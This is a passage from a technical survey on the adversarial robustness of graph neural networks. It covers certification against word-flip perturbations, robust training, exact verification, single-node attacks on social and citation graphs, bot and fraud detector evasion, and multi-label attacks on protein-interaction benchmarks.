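where X′ is the perturbed feature matrix. If m(y) is positive for every rival class, no allowed set of flips changes the prediction. Computing m(y) exactly is difficult because flips are discrete and the ReLU makes the problem non-convex, so Zügner and Günnemann relax both.

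The relaxation of the ReLU starts from a lower limit R and an upper limit S on the input of each hidden unit. To find S for a unit in the first layer, the method adds up the largest increases that q flips per paper and Q flips in total could cause. If R and S have the same sign, the ReLU is linear over the whole range and needs no relaxation. Otherwise, for an input z, the relaxed output h may take any value that satisfies

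h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ S(z − R)/(S − R)

With R = −1 and S = 3, an input of 0 gives a true output of 0, but the relaxed output can be anything from 0 to 0.75. The relaxed problem lets the attacker use outputs that the real network cannot produce. Its minimum can be lower than the true worst margin but never higher, so a positive minimum still proves that the attacker cannot change the prediction.

The second relaxation allows fractional flips between 0 and 1, as PGD does on binary data, and limits their sums to q and Q. The whole problem then becomes a linear program. Zügner and Günnemann state a theorem that allowing fractional flips does not change the minimum, because an optimal solution always consists of whole flips. A small example suggests that this can fail. With one word x and a margin of ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x), the margin is ½ whether the word is absent or present, but 0 at half a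 flip, and relaxing the ReLUs does not lower any of these values. The certificate is still valid, since allowing extra perturbations can only lower the minimum. At worst, the method fails to certify some papers it could otherwise have certified.

### From the dual to a verdict

Solving a linear program for every paper and every rival class would be slow. Each such minimisation has a companion maximisation problem, its dual, and every feasible candidate for the dual gives a value no higher than the true minimum. The method can therefore evaluate one reasonable candidate and stop. This takes a pass backwards through the GCN and gives a bound of the form

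b − (sum of the largest allowed gains)

Here b is a lower bound on the margin before any flips, with a deduction for the relaxed ReLUs. Each gain is an estimate of how much one flip could reduce the margin.

Suppose b is 1.15, the three best flips in paper A have gains of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and the best flip in paper B has a gain of 0.2. With q = 2 and Q = 3, the attacker can make two flips in A and one in B, for a total gain of 1.1. The bound is 0.05, so the prediction is certified against this rival class. With q = 3, the attacker can make all three flips in A, for a total gain of 1.2. Even if b stays the same, the bound falls to −0.05 and the proof fails.

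If the proof fails, the prediction may still be robust, so the method then applies the selected flips to the real GCN, with its ordinary ReLUs. If the label changes, those flips are an adversarial example and the paper is vulnerable. If the label stays the same, the paper is undecided, because other flips might still change it.

Searching for the best dual candidate instead of using the default one improved the results only slightly. On average, it raised the largest budget certified for a paper by 0.54 flips on Cora-ML, 0.18 on Citeseer and 2.3 on PubMed.

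### Ordinary GCNs at twelve flips

For GCNs with ordinary training, the method left at most 30% of papers undecided on any of the three graphs, whatever the value of Q. At Q = 12, it certified 54% of papers on Cora-ML and showed that about a quarter were vulnerable. On Citeseer, it certified only 17% and showed that about two thirds were vulnerable.

The papers that withstood the most flips usually had neighbours that shared a predicted class. On Cora-ML, almost every paper certified as robust to 50 or more flips had at least 80% of its two-link neighbourhood in one predicted class. Papers with a medium number of links tended to be the most robust. Zügner and Günnemann suggest that a paper with few links depends heavily on each neighbour, while one with many links gives the attacker more places to make changes.

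A certificate covers every perturbation within its budget, so it holds against any attack restricted to that set, including PGD with a thousand restarts, Nettack limited to word flips, and attacks not yet invented. It does not cover Nettack's full attack, which can also change edges, because even one changed edge is outside the budget. The certificate also assumes fixed weights, so it covers evasion but not poisoning.

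### Training with the bound

Adversarial training with PGD may underestimate the worst-case loss. Zügner and Günnemann train on their bound instead, which can only overestimate the danger. If g(y) is the lower bound on the worst margin against class y, their robust hinge loss is

sum over rival classes y of max(0, M − g(y))

The hinge loss is zero once the model has a guaranteed margin of at least M against every rival. Robust cross-entropy, a simpler alternative, puts the bounds into the usual cross-entropy in place of the scores, but it keeps falling as the margin grows and so encourages overconfidence. Zügner and Günnemann add the hinge loss to the ordinary cross-entropy on the real GCN, which keeps the model accurate on clean data.

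They also apply the hinge loss to unlabelled papers, using the model's current prediction as the class to protect. This extends robust training to papers far from any label, which PGD training on labelled papers leaves out. But an unlabelled paper's current prediction may be wrong, and a large guaranteed margin would make the mistake harder to correct. The required margin is therefore log(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, for labelled papers and only log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4, for unlabelled ones.

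The table compares ordinary training with this method at Q = 12. All models were two-layer GCNs with 32 hidden units, trained on labels for 10% of the papers, and the figures are averages over five random splits.

| Graph | Papers | Training | Certified for 12 flips | Mean largest certified budget | Clean accuracy, unlabelled papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 3,312 | Ordinary | 17% | 6.8 flips | 67% |
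| Citeseer | 3,312 | Robust | 76% | 18.5 flips | 68% |
| Cora-ML | 2,995 | Ordinary | 54% | 16.4 flips | 83% |
| Cora-ML | 2,995 | Robust | 91% | 35.6 flips | 83% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | Ordinary | 15% | 5.8 flips | 86% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | Robust | 63% | 47.6 flips | 86% |

Clean accuracy on unlabelled papers hardly changed. The main drop was on PubMed's labelled papers, where accuracy fell from 99% to 90%, close to the level on unlabelled ones.

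The three verdicts help to show that training on the bound makes a model more robust, not just easier to certify, which accuracy under attack alone could not show. On Cora-ML, about a quarter of the ordinary model's predictions were demonstrably vulnerable, so at most 75% could have been robust. At least 91% of the robustly trained model's predictions were robust, a gain of at least 16 percentage points. On Citeseer, the same calculation gives a gain of at least 43 points.

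On Cora-ML, 91% of predictions are certified, but the model's clean accuracy is about 85%, so some certified predictions must be wrong. Since 9% of predictions lack a certificate, at least 76% of all papers will keep a correct label under any allowed attack. For the ordinary model, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 39%.

Zügner and Günnemann's robustly trained Citeseer model has no certificate for 24% of its predictions, so their claim that an attack with up to 12 flips "cannot do any harm" to it is too strong.

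### Gains at other budgets

The certified gain from robust training depends on how many flips the attacker can make. Zügner and Günnemann trained three models on Cora-ML with different budgets Q, and each certified the most papers at the budget used in its own training. The better choice of loss also depends on the budget. On Cora-ML, robust cross-entropy certified only 77% of papers at 12 flips, compared with 91% for the hinge loss that included unlabelled papers. But the largest budget certified per paper was higher on average with robust cross-entropy, at 38.6 flips against 35.6.

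Training for a larger budget reduced accuracy somewhat. When Q rose from 12 to 48 on Citeseer, accuracy fell from 99% to 87% on labelled papers but only from 68% to 66% on test papers.

### Exact answers for small neighbourhoods

These results date from 2019 and concern shallow networks. Some later work tries to eliminate the undecided cases. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes GNNev, a program that translates the network and the attacker's options into constraints and uses a solver to search for a perturbation that changes the label. If the solver finishes, it returns either such a perturbation or a proof that none exists.

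To save time, GNNev starts with only the last layer and lets the outputs of earlier layers take any value within precomputed limits. If the label can't change even with this extra freedom, the proof is complete. Otherwise GNNev adds the constraints for the previous layer and tries again. The method handles three-layer GraphSAGE models that combine neighbours by a sum, a maximum or a mean.

Liu and colleagues tested feature changes on two fraud-detection graphs, Amazon with 11,944 nodes and Yelp with 45,954. They let one attribute at a time vary between its lowest and highest values in the data. GNNev finished every run within its limit of 300 seconds per node. For the models that average over neighbours, changing a single attribute could alter the prediction for up to 75.8% of the tested nodes. On Amazon, varying only username length between 1 and 10 could change 29.1% of predictions.

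These percentages cover only 1,000 nodes that Liu and colleagues sampled from each graph, all of them correctly classified and with between 2 and 200 nodes in their three-link neighbourhoods. Amazon has about 29 edges per node, so many of its neighbourhoods are probably much larger than 200 nodes. The budget also differs from a limit on word flips, because an attribute may move across its entire observed range. Liu and colleagues verified models on Cora and Citeseer only against changes to edges.

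### Bounds for small continuous noise

Tumlin, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features*, return to bounds that can leave cases undecided. Their tool, GNNV, passes a set of possible feature matrices through the network and checks whether every output is acceptable. It handles the linear steps exactly and relaxes the ReLUs. The tests covered power grids with 24 to 118 nodes and the classification of whole protein graphs, so the results don't directly apply to node labels in citation networks.

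On the PROTEINS benchmark, with changes of up to 0.02 per feature value, GNNV certified 139 of 167 graphs. CORA, an older tool unrelated to the citation graph of the same name, certified 124 for the same model, so the certified share depends on the verifier as well as the model. GNNV took 16.5 seconds per graph and CORA took 0.14. On ENZYMES, whose graphs average about 33 nodes, neither tool certified any of 81 graphs at that noise level.

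Tumlin and colleagues attribute GNNV's advantage to tighter bounds, but its input set may be another reason. They describe a set in which a single coefficient per feature scales the change at all nodes together. This allows a feature to rise at every node, but not to rise at one node and fall at its neighbour, although a limit on each value would permit both. If the software follows this description, its guarantees cover fewer perturbations than the stated limit allows.

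### Guarantees from votes

Other methods certify a specially built classifier instead of an existing GCN. *AGNNCert* (2025) uses a hash function to divide a graph into subgraphs, classifies each one, and takes a vote. If each altered node can affect only one vote and the winning class leads by 51, then 25 altered nodes cannot change the result, because they can reduce the lead by at most 50. The size of the change to a node's features does not matter, so rewriting a paper's entire word list counts as one altered node.

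The paper reports guarantees for up to 200 altered edges and nodes in node classification, and up to 25 in graph classification. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) extends the approach to changes made before training, with guarantees for up to 25 altered edges and nodes in node classification. These figures are the most changes at which any predictions remained certified, and most predictions may lose their certificates with far fewer. In both methods, using more subgraphs lets the vote withstand more changes but lowers accuracy on clean data.

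Randomised smoothing also relies on votes. It makes many random changes to the input, runs the classifier on each version and returns the most common label. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann adapted the method to sparse binary data in 2020. Since it only needs to run the classifier, it avoids relaxing each ReLU. But it has to estimate the true vote shares from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99%. Liu and colleagues therefore do not compare it directly with their exact proofs. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed classifier, not to a single run of the original GCN.

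## One altered account in a social graph

A certificate for 12 flips covers changes to any papers in the receptive field, including the one under attack. *Single-Node Attack for Fooling Graph Neural Networks* (Finkelshtein, Baskin and colleagues, 2020) limits the attacker to one node other than the target. On a social platform, this attacker controls one account and wants the platform's classifier to mislabel somebody else's. This is an influencer attack at test time, and it changes only features. A journal version with the same title appeared in 2022.

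### The search and its limits

Let v be the target, a the attacker node and η the change to the attacker's features. The attack looks for

max over η of ℓ(f(A, X′; θ)ᵥ, yᵥ)

where X′ is the feature matrix with η added to row a. It takes up to 20 gradient steps. To force a particular wrong label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead.

The attack can change at most a share ε₀ of the node's features. A second limit, ε∞, caps the change to each value and applies only to continuous features.

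Finkelshtein and colleagues tested the attack on three citation graphs and on a Twitter graph that Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2017. The Twitter graph has 4,971 accounts labeled as hateful or not and 95,415 unlabeled accounts. Its original features were averages of GloVe vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers. Finkelshtein and colleagues instead used the text to describe each account by how often it uses each of the 10,000 most frequent words. With these features, the gradient identifies words that an account could use more or less often.

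| Graph | Features | Non-zero features, average node | Features the attacker may change | Average non-zero value | Largest change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1,433 | 19 | 14 | binary | one flip |
| Citeseer | 3,703 | 33 | 37 | binary | one flip |
| PubMed | 500 | 50 | 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Twitter | 10,000 | 520 | 1,000 | 0.0009 | 0.01 |

The paper's description of these changes as slight fits only some of the graphs. On Citeseer the attacker may flip more words than the average paper contains. On Twitter the attacker may change almost twice as many words as the average account uses, each by up to 11 times the average frequency. The main text gives a different cap on each value, 0.1, for both PubMed and Twitter.

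### Choosing the attacker node

The basic version picks the attacker node at random from the target's receptive field. For a two-layer GCN, that field contains few of Cora's 2,708 papers, so the claim that an "arbitrary" node can change any prediction holds only within this neighbourhood.

An attacker who can choose the node can use either of two methods. The gradient method computes the gradient of the target's loss once, on the clean graph, and picks the node whose features have the largest gradient. The topology method picks the target's neighbour with the fewest neighbours of its own. Choosing a node by topology requires no access to the model, and Finkelshtein and colleagues call it black-box, but the attacker still needs gradients from the model or a surrogate to compute the feature change.

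The GCN's aggregation formula explains why a neighbour with few links is a good choice. Neighbour u enters the target's weighted sum with weight 1/√(dᵥdᵤ), where both counts include the self-link. Suppose the target has four links, so dᵥ = 5. A neighbour with no other friends has dᵤ = 2 and a weight of 0.32, while one with 199 links has dᵤ = 200 and a weight of 0.03. A second layer widens the gap. If the two accounts have no neighbours in common,

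[Â²]ᵥᵤ = (1/√(dᵥdᵤ)) × (1/dᵥ + 1/dᵤ)

The two weights are now 0.22 and 0.0065, a ratio of 34 to 1. After the first layer, a popular account's vector consists mostly of its friends' features, so its own features contribute little to the target.

The reverse holds when one perturbation is meant to damage the whole graph. Mafi and colleagues derive an attack that divides the change among the nodes in proportion to their degree, or number of links.

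### Losses by graph and model

Averaged over the four graphs, a GCN's accuracy fell by 9.4 percentage points with a random attacker node, 23.1 with one chosen by gradient and 24.8 with one chosen by topology. But the paper's summary gives 7 points for a random node and 35 for a chosen one, and its discussion of the results gives 11 for a random node. The 35 matches only the Twitter result, where a node chosen by gradient lowered the GCN's accuracy by 35.2 points. The Twitter test set has only 249 accounts, so each accuracy measured on it has a sampling error of up to about 3 points.

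The next table gives accuracy under attack for several models, in per cent. SGC is a GCN without the ReLU, and GAT is the graph attention network. For comparison, the last column gives accuracy when the attacker alters the target itself.

| Graph | Model | No attack | Random node | Random non-neighbour | Chosen by gradient | Chosen by topology | Target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | SGC | 79.9 | 70.4 | 75.9 | 60.4 | 55.9 | 45.1 |
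| Cora | GraphSAGE | 78.7 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 56.2 | 57.5 | 47.7 |
| Cora | GAT | 78.2 | 67.9 | 72.4 | 58.2 | 59.4 | 55.4 |
| Citeseer | SGC | 67.9 | 46.6 | 59.5 | 35.8 | 33.4 | 22.6 |
| Citeseer | GraphSAGE | 66.0 | 44.7 | 60.2 | 28.1 | 29.8 | 21.9 |
| Citeseer | GAT | 65.6 | 45.4 | 54.7 | 37.0 | 36.6 | 31.1 |
| PubMed | GCN | 78.5 | 74.3 | 75.5 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 46.3 |
| PubMed | GraphSAGE | 75.9 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 46.5 | 43.6 | 41.1 |
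| PubMed | GAT | 75.0 | 68.9 | 70.5 | 52.0 | 51.5 | 47.7 |

Each figure combines separate attacks, one per target, so the GCN's drop from 78.5% to 66.0% on PubMed means that about one target in eight would go from correctly to incorrectly classified when attacked individually.

Forcing a particular label is much harder. Against a GCN, attacks from a randomly chosen node succeeded for 9.1% of targets on Cora, 21.6% on Citeseer and 12.7% on PubMed. Choosing the node by topology raised these rates to 17.0%, 30.9% and 17.2%. These results fall far short of the paper's claim that an attacker can force "any target node to a chosen label."

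The results for GIN, a model that sums over neighbours, are less reliable. Its clean accuracy on Cora is only 57.7%, and the paper lists 14.9% under one random attacker node. Two random attackers leave it at 32.5% and one chosen attacker at about 26%, so the 14.9% is probably a misprint.

### Distance, neighbours and extra attackers

Closer attackers did more damage. In the two-layer models, the paper reports that restricting the attacker to non-neighbours cut the average drop in accuracy from 11 points to 5. Finkelshtein and colleagues also trained eight-layer models, which in principle let an attacker act from eight links away. In these models, accuracy under attack rose with distance up to four links and then levelled off. They suggest that the extra layers learn to pass on little of their input.

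The effect of a neighbour's degree is less clear, because the topology method selects a node that both links directly to the target and has few other links. If GraphSAGE averages over neighbours, it gives every neighbour of the target the same weight and keeps each node's own vector separate from its neighbours' average, so having few links should bring little advantage. Yet the topology method lowered GraphSAGE's accuracy on PubMed to 43.6%, compared with 72.2% for a random node. For this model, most of the benefit therefore probably comes from the direct link. Comparing neighbours with few links to neighbours with many would settle the question, but Finkelshtein and colleagues did not run that test.

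For the GCN, the topology method beat the gradient method on every graph except Twitter. Finkelshtein and colleagues think a single gradient step is not enough to distinguish between several harmful attackers. This explanation does not fit SGC well. SGC is linear, so the gradients for all candidate nodes point in the same direction and differ only in length, by the factor [Â²]ᵥₐ. The two methods should therefore usually pick the same node, and the 4.5-point gap on Cora must have some other cause.

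Adding attacker nodes also strengthens the attack. On PubMed, accuracy fell from 74.3% with one random node to 69.9% with two, 66.9% with three and 59.7% with five. One well-chosen node lowered accuracy to 66.0%, about the same as three random ones.

Erasing the attacker's features had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 77.8%, because the damage comes from what the altered node contributes to its neighbours. Changing edges was still more effective than changing features. Changing the single most damaging edge anywhere in the graph reduced the GCN's accuracy on PubMed to 15.3%.

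### Defences against a single node

Finkelshtein and colleagues tried adversarial training on PubMed. At each training step, they attacked every labelled paper through one other node, then minimised the average of the clean and attacked losses. They chose the attacker node at random in one version and by topology in the other.

Neither version of adversarial training protected the GCN, even against the attack used in training. Under a random attacker node, the ordinary GCN kept 74.3% accuracy and the two adversarially trained versions kept 73.5% and 72.9%. Under an attacker chosen by topology, the figures were 66.0%, 64.8% and 64.7% respectively. Clean accuracy also fell, from 78.5% to 76.0%. Finkelshtein and colleagues attribute the failure to PubMed's small training set, because the model did not generalise beyond its 60 labelled papers. The Twitter graph, with 4,474 labelled training accounts,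 would have been a better test, but they report adversarial training only for PubMed.

They also attacked the robustly trained GCN of Zügner and Günnemann and concluded that such models are as vulnerable as an ordinary GCN. Their figures for Cora do not support this. The robust model kept 66.5% accuracy against an attacker chosen by topology, while SGC kept 55.9%. Against attackers that were not neighbours, the robust model lost 0.3 points and SGC lost 4.0.

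The conclusion holds better on Citeseer, where the robust model's accuracy fell from only 58.0% on clean data to 29.5% under the topology attack, below SGC's 33.4%. The attack budgets may explain why the gain from robust training survived the change of attack on Cora but largely disappeared on Citeseer. Zügner and Günnemann trained for at most 12 flips in most of their experiments. If Finkelshtein and colleagues kept that setting, their attack exceeded it only slightly on Cora, with 14 flips, but threefold on Citeseer, with 37.

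The Soft Medoid, a defence designed for graphs with adversarial edges, fared worse. It replaces the GCN's weighted sum with one that favours the neighbours closest to the rest. Under a random attacker node, a GCN with this change fell from 78.8% to 48.8% on Cora and from 68.2% to 22.1% on Citeseer, while SGC with no defence kept 70.4% on Cora and 46.6% on Citeseer. This may be because the Soft Medoid's weights depend on the features, so an altered neighbour can also change how much the others count.

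### What an account holder can change

The owner of an account cannot set its feature vector directly, because the platform computes it from the account's posts. Suppose that each Twitter feature is a word's share of everything an account has posted, and that an account has posted 5,000 words. Raising one new word's share to 0.01 takes about 50 uses. Raising 50 new words to that share takes 5,000 more words, which would then be half of the account's text. The limit allows the attacker to change 1,000 features, but 100 new words at a share of 0.01 would already take up the entire text.

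Finkelshtein and colleagues note that the attack usually changes fewer features than it is allowed to, and they show that it still works on PubMed under smaller limits on each value. But they varied the limits only on the citation graphs, so the Twitter result depends on a budget that allows many accounts nobody could have written.

Lei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Intruding with Words*, measured how much weaker an attack becomes when its features have to come from text. They added new papers to citation graphs instead of altering existing ones, so the figures do not transfer directly to altered accounts, but the obstacle is the same. With freely chosen feature vectors, the attack reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 87.2% to 31.1%. Converting such vectors back into text produced incoherent writing and left accuracy between about 66% and 77%. When a language model wrote readable but misleading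 papers, accuracy stayed between about 81% and 86%.

Attackers did better when they worked from word counts. Lei and colleagues first computed which words a paper should contain and then asked a language model to write a text using them. Accuracy fell to about 48% when the defender also used word counts, but only to about 78% when the defender computed features with a neural encoder. The attacker therefore benefits from knowing how the platform computes its features. The texts came from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, and newer models can probably fit more of the required words into a readable post.

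An attacker also has to control the right account. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, assume that the attacker can reach only some of the nodes. They choose which of these to alter without access to the model, using the relationship between a GNN's gradients and random walks on the graph. *GAIM* (2024), which presents another attack on node features, notes that celebrity accounts are hard to reach. This restriction matters little for a single target, because the formula above favours neighbours with few links, and those accounts are probably easier to hijack.

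Many attackers would add a new account rather than hijack an existing one. *Non-target-specific Node Injection Attacks* (2020) argues that manipulating existing members of Facebook or Twitter is more expensive than adding fake users. Finkelshtein and colleagues added a new node to PubMed, linked only to the target, and accuracy fell to 10.1%. This attack also adds an edge, so it is no longer a pure feature perturbation.

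### Detectors of bots, hate speech and fraud

Recent tests on real detectors rarely match the single-node setting. Most change many accounts at once, add new ones, or alter the target's own features. It is therefore still uncertain whether the 35-point loss on Twitter would persist under realistic limits, though these tests give some idea of their effect.

The success of an attack seems to depend heavily on which fields can change. *BotSSCL* (2024) altered seven features of Twitter accounts to fool a bot detector that is not clearly graph-based. Changing user metadata succeeded for 0.5% of 200 accounts, tweet metadata for 2.5%, and tweet timing for 12.5%. When all three groups could change, the attack succeeded for only 4.0%, even though changing timing alone was still allowed. The search must have missed successful attacks, so the low rates partly reflect a weak search.

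*BotMoE* (2023) copied real users' features onto the bots in TwiBot-20, a standard Twitter dataset. Replacing all the metadata reduced the accuracy of SGBot, a traditional feature-based detector, from 76.8% to 35.9%. The paper's own detector, which combines text, metadata and the graph, lost 9.9% when every bot's text was replaced with real users' text. *What Does the Bot Say?* (2024) used language models to disguise the bots, in some cases by changing both what they write and whom they follow. BotRGCN, a graph-based detector, lost 7.7% of its accuracy on average.

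Two tests approximate the lower and upper limits of what a bot operator might do with text. The milder one, in *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026), edits bot posts until their numbers of links, hashtags and mentions resemble those in human posts. It doesn't change vocabulary or topics, as a real language model would. The harsher test, also from 2026, moves the feature values directly towards the human distribution, whether or not any posts could produce them. The single-node attack on Twitter resembles the harsher test in this respect.

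Someone who edits a hateful post to evade detection also has to keep it hateful. *HateBench* (2025) tested such attacks on detectors that read posts without using a graph. Excluding one paraphrasing attack, between 71% and 100% of the altered posts it sampled were still hateful. Most of the attacks needed more than 100 queries to the detector per post. An attacker who alters a neighbour's account instead has more freedom, because that account's posts don't have to be hateful.

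Other work changes the network along with the accounts. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RoBCtrl*, argue that bot operators control few accounts and cannot compute a detector's gradients, so their attack generates new accounts and uses trial and error to learn where to link them. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026), language models run whole networks of bots that imitate human communities. GNN detectors reached 61.9% accuracy on them, compared with 72.7% and 80.5% on two earlier simulated bot networks. For fraud, *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) also injects new nodes. The closest test of features alone is Liu and colleagues' exact verification on Amazon, where one of the attributes is username length, which users can choose.

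Text-only attacks on citation and shopping graphs suggest that unaltered neighbours offer some protection. *ZeroGAR* (2026) reports an average relative loss of 8.3% for GNN-based predictors and over 20% for models that classify mainly from a node's text. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) altered the data before training. For their baseline with simple text features, text edits caused a relative loss of at most 7.9%, and edge changes caused at most 15.5%.

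The protection varies with the model and with how it turns text into features. In *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026), a text-only attack on Cora lowered the accuracy of a GCN with weighted word counts by 1.3 points, from 85.5% to 84.2%. Under the same kind of attack, GraphSAGE with a neural text encoder lost 21.7 points, from 86.0% to 64.3%, more than the 15.9 points it lost to edge changes. GraphSAGE gives a node's own features a separate path to the prediction, so neighbours can do less to offset an altered text.

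## Protein-interaction graphs and adversarial perturbations used as training data

In the citation and social graphs of the last two sections, every node has one correct label, and a successful attack replaces it with a wrong one. A protein usually has several functions, so a node in a protein-interaction graph can have dozens of correct labels, and an attack may remove only some of them. Researchers have also used adversarial perturbations on protein graphs to improve predictions on clean data rather than to defend against attacks.

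### Two protein benchmarks

PPI, a benchmark Hamilton and colleagues used to test GraphSAGE, consists of 24 graphs, each for a different human tissue. Nodes are proteins and edges are interactions between them. The graphs contain 56,944 nodes and 818,716 edges in total, an average of about 2,370 proteins per graph and 28.8 links per protein. Models train on 20 graphs, with two others for validation and two for testing. Veličković and colleagues used the same data for their graph attention network, with 44,906 proteins for training and 5,524 for testing.

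Each protein has 50 features and up to 121 labels from the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes and their products do. The features describe the protein's gene using three kinds of gene set: genes in the same region of a chromosome, genes that share a short regulatory sequence, and genes whose activity changes together in immune cells.

A feature perturbation on PPI is therefore a change to a gene's annotation. If a feature records whether a gene belongs to a set, the smallest meaningful change adds the gene to the set or removes it, much as a change in Cora adds or removes a word. A shift of 0.01 in such a feature has no biological meaning. An attacker can't move a gene to another chromosome, so these changes would realistically come from database errors, which are the kind of harm without an attacker that Günnemann had in mind.

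A protein's own features predict little by themselves. A classifier that ignores the edges reaches an F1 score (defined below) of 0.422, barely above the 0.396 from random guessing. Hamilton and colleagues' GraphSAGE models scored between 0.500 and 0.612, and Veličković and colleagues raised GraphSAGE's score to 0.768 by changing its architecture. Their attention network scored 0.973, or 0.934 when it gave all neighbours equal weight. Nearly all the predictive power comes from combining the features of many proteins.

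This gives an attacker many places to make changes. The attention network here has three layers. With 28.8 links per protein, three steps would reach over 20,000 proteins if no neighbourhoods overlapped. A tissue graph has only about 2,370 proteins, so a typical protein's receptive field probably covers much of its tissue graph.

PPI is better suited to evasion tests than the standard citation graphs. Its test graphs are absent during training, so a defender cannot simply store a clean copy of them. Every protein in the training graphs is labeled, so the loss in adversarial training with PGD covers all of them, whereas on Cora it covers only 140 papers. However, humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, so many proteins must occur in several of the 24 graphs, and many of those in the test graphs probably also appear in the training graphs.

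The second benchmark, ogbn-proteins, belongs to the Open Graph Benchmark, a collection of large graph datasets. Kong and colleagues point out that its proteins have no input features. Only the edges have feature vectors, so researchers build one for each protein by averaging or summing the vectors of its edges.

Whether node features are averages or sums of edge features affects how much an attacker must change the edge data to produce a given perturbation. For a protein with four edges, shifting the average of one edge feature by 0.1 requires changing the edge values by 0.4 in total. For a protein with 200 edges, the same shift requires a total change of 20. If the features are sums, a shift of 0.1 requires a total change of 0.1, regardless of the number of edges. The same limit ε on X can therefore correspond to very different amounts of change in the underlying data.

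Each edge also contributes to the features of both its endpoints, so a real change to one edge would alter two rows of X, while a gradient attack on X can perturb each row independently. If the GNN also uses edge features in message passing, a real change would affect the prediction through those features too.

### Attacking 121 labels at once

A softmax makes the classes compete, because their probabilities have to add up to one. On PPI, the attention network instead applies a sigmoid to each label's score s_c, which gives a separate probability p_c = 1/(1 + e^(−s_c)). The loss for one protein is a sum over the labels,

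ℓ = −Σ_c [ y_c log p_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − p_c) ]

where y_c is 1 if the protein has label c and 0 otherwise. The derivative with respect to s_c is p_c − y_c, and PGD needs no other change. The attacker can now remove a correct label without putting another in its place, or add a false one while all the correct labels stay.

A margin loss needs more adjustment because the usual margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, requires a single correct class, and a node may have 40 correct labels. Each label instead has its own margin, (2y_c − 1)s_c, which is negative when the model gets that label wrong at a threshold of 0.5.

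As described earlier, an attack that uses cross-entropy gives the most weight to nodes that the model already misclassifies. Within a single protein, it likewise gives the most weight to labels that the model already predicts wrongly. A wrongly predicted label and a correctly predicted one may call for opposite changes to the same feature, and the attack then favours the wrongly predicted label, where it has nothing left to gain. Applying the hyperbolic tangent to each label's margin should reduce this problem, as it does for nodes.

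With 121 decisions per protein, there is no single event of misclassification, and the measured damage depends on the score. F1 is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the correct labels that the model predicts, FP the false labels it predicts and FN the correct labels it misses. Exact match requires all 121 decisions to be right. The table applies these measures to a protein with 40 true labels, all of which the model predicts correctly before the attack.

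| Effect of the attack | F1 | Exact match | Share of the 121 decisions still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Removes 1 true label | 0.987 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Removes 10 true labels | 0.857 | 0 | 91.7% |
| Adds 10 false labels | 0.889 | 0 | 91.7% |
| Removes all 40 true labels | 0 | 0 | 66.9% |

An attacker can lower exact match by flipping only the weakest label of each protein. Lowering F1 requires changing many labels, and removing true labels lowers it more than adding the same number of false ones. The share of correct decisions is the most misleading of the three metrics, because it stays at 67% even when the model misses every function of the protein.

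Exact match has the opposite fault. A model that gets each label right 99% of the time, independently of the others, gets all 121 right for only 30% of proteins, which leaves little room for an attack to lower the score.

Papers on PPI usually report micro-F1, which pools the counts over all proteins before computing the score, so proteins with many labels have more weight. Suppose a model correctly predicts all 40 labels of one protein and all 4 labels of another. Micro-F1 falls to 0.952 whether an attack makes the model miss all 4 labels of the second protein or 4 of the 40 labels of the first. The average of the two proteins' own F1 scores would fall to 0.5 under the first attack and 0.97 under the second.

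A model can also have a robust F1 score without making useful predictions, so F1 under attack has to be read alongside the clean score. For example, if a model assigns all 121 labels to every protein, no feature change can alter its predictions, and it scores 0.497 on a protein with 40 labels, which is higher than random guessing scores on PPI as a whole.

The usual metric on ogbn-proteins is ROC-AUC, which for one label is the probability that the model scores a random protein with the label higher than a random protein without it. An attack that lowers the label's score by the same amount for every protein could stop the model from predicting the label at all, yet leave ROC-AUC unchanged. An attack has to change the ranking of proteins to lower ROC-AUC, so a perturbation that PGD finds with cross-entropy may appear weaker under ROC-AUC than under F1.

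### A missing test

A brief search of preprints found no PGD or FGSM attacks on PPI's node features, although one may exist. The May 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues reports its feature attacks on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. Those graphs have one label per paper, so the error rates cannot stand in for results on proteins. The attention network's score of 0.973 was measured on unperturbed features, and how far it would fall under attack is unknown.

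The test would not be difficult to run. No edges connect the two test graphs, so an evaluator could attack each one separately, keep the most damaging restart for each, and pool the label counts. All the errors within one tissue would have to come from a single feature matrix. For GraphSAGE, Hamilton and colleagues sample neighbours at random, 25 per node in one layer and 10 in the other. An evaluator would therefore have to average gradients over several draws and repeat the final predictions to avoid confusing sampling noise with the effect of the attack. The results should list the labels removed and added as well as micro-F1.

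### FLAG

The adversarial perturbations that researchers have applied to protein graphs are used in training. FLAG, the gradient-reusing method by Kong and colleagues mentioned earlier, treats perturbed features as additional training data.

1. Draw a random change for each feature value, uniformly between −α and α.
2. Run the GNN on the perturbed features and compute the loss on the labelled nodes.
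3. Run one backward pass, which gives the gradients for the weights and for the features. Add 1/M of the weight gradient to a running total.
4. Move each feature value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. After M passes through steps 2 to 4, update the weights once, using the total.

Kong and colleagues use M = 3. FLAG keeps the weights fixed until all M passes are complete, whereas the "free" training described earlier updates them after every pass, so each perturbation targets weights that have just changed.

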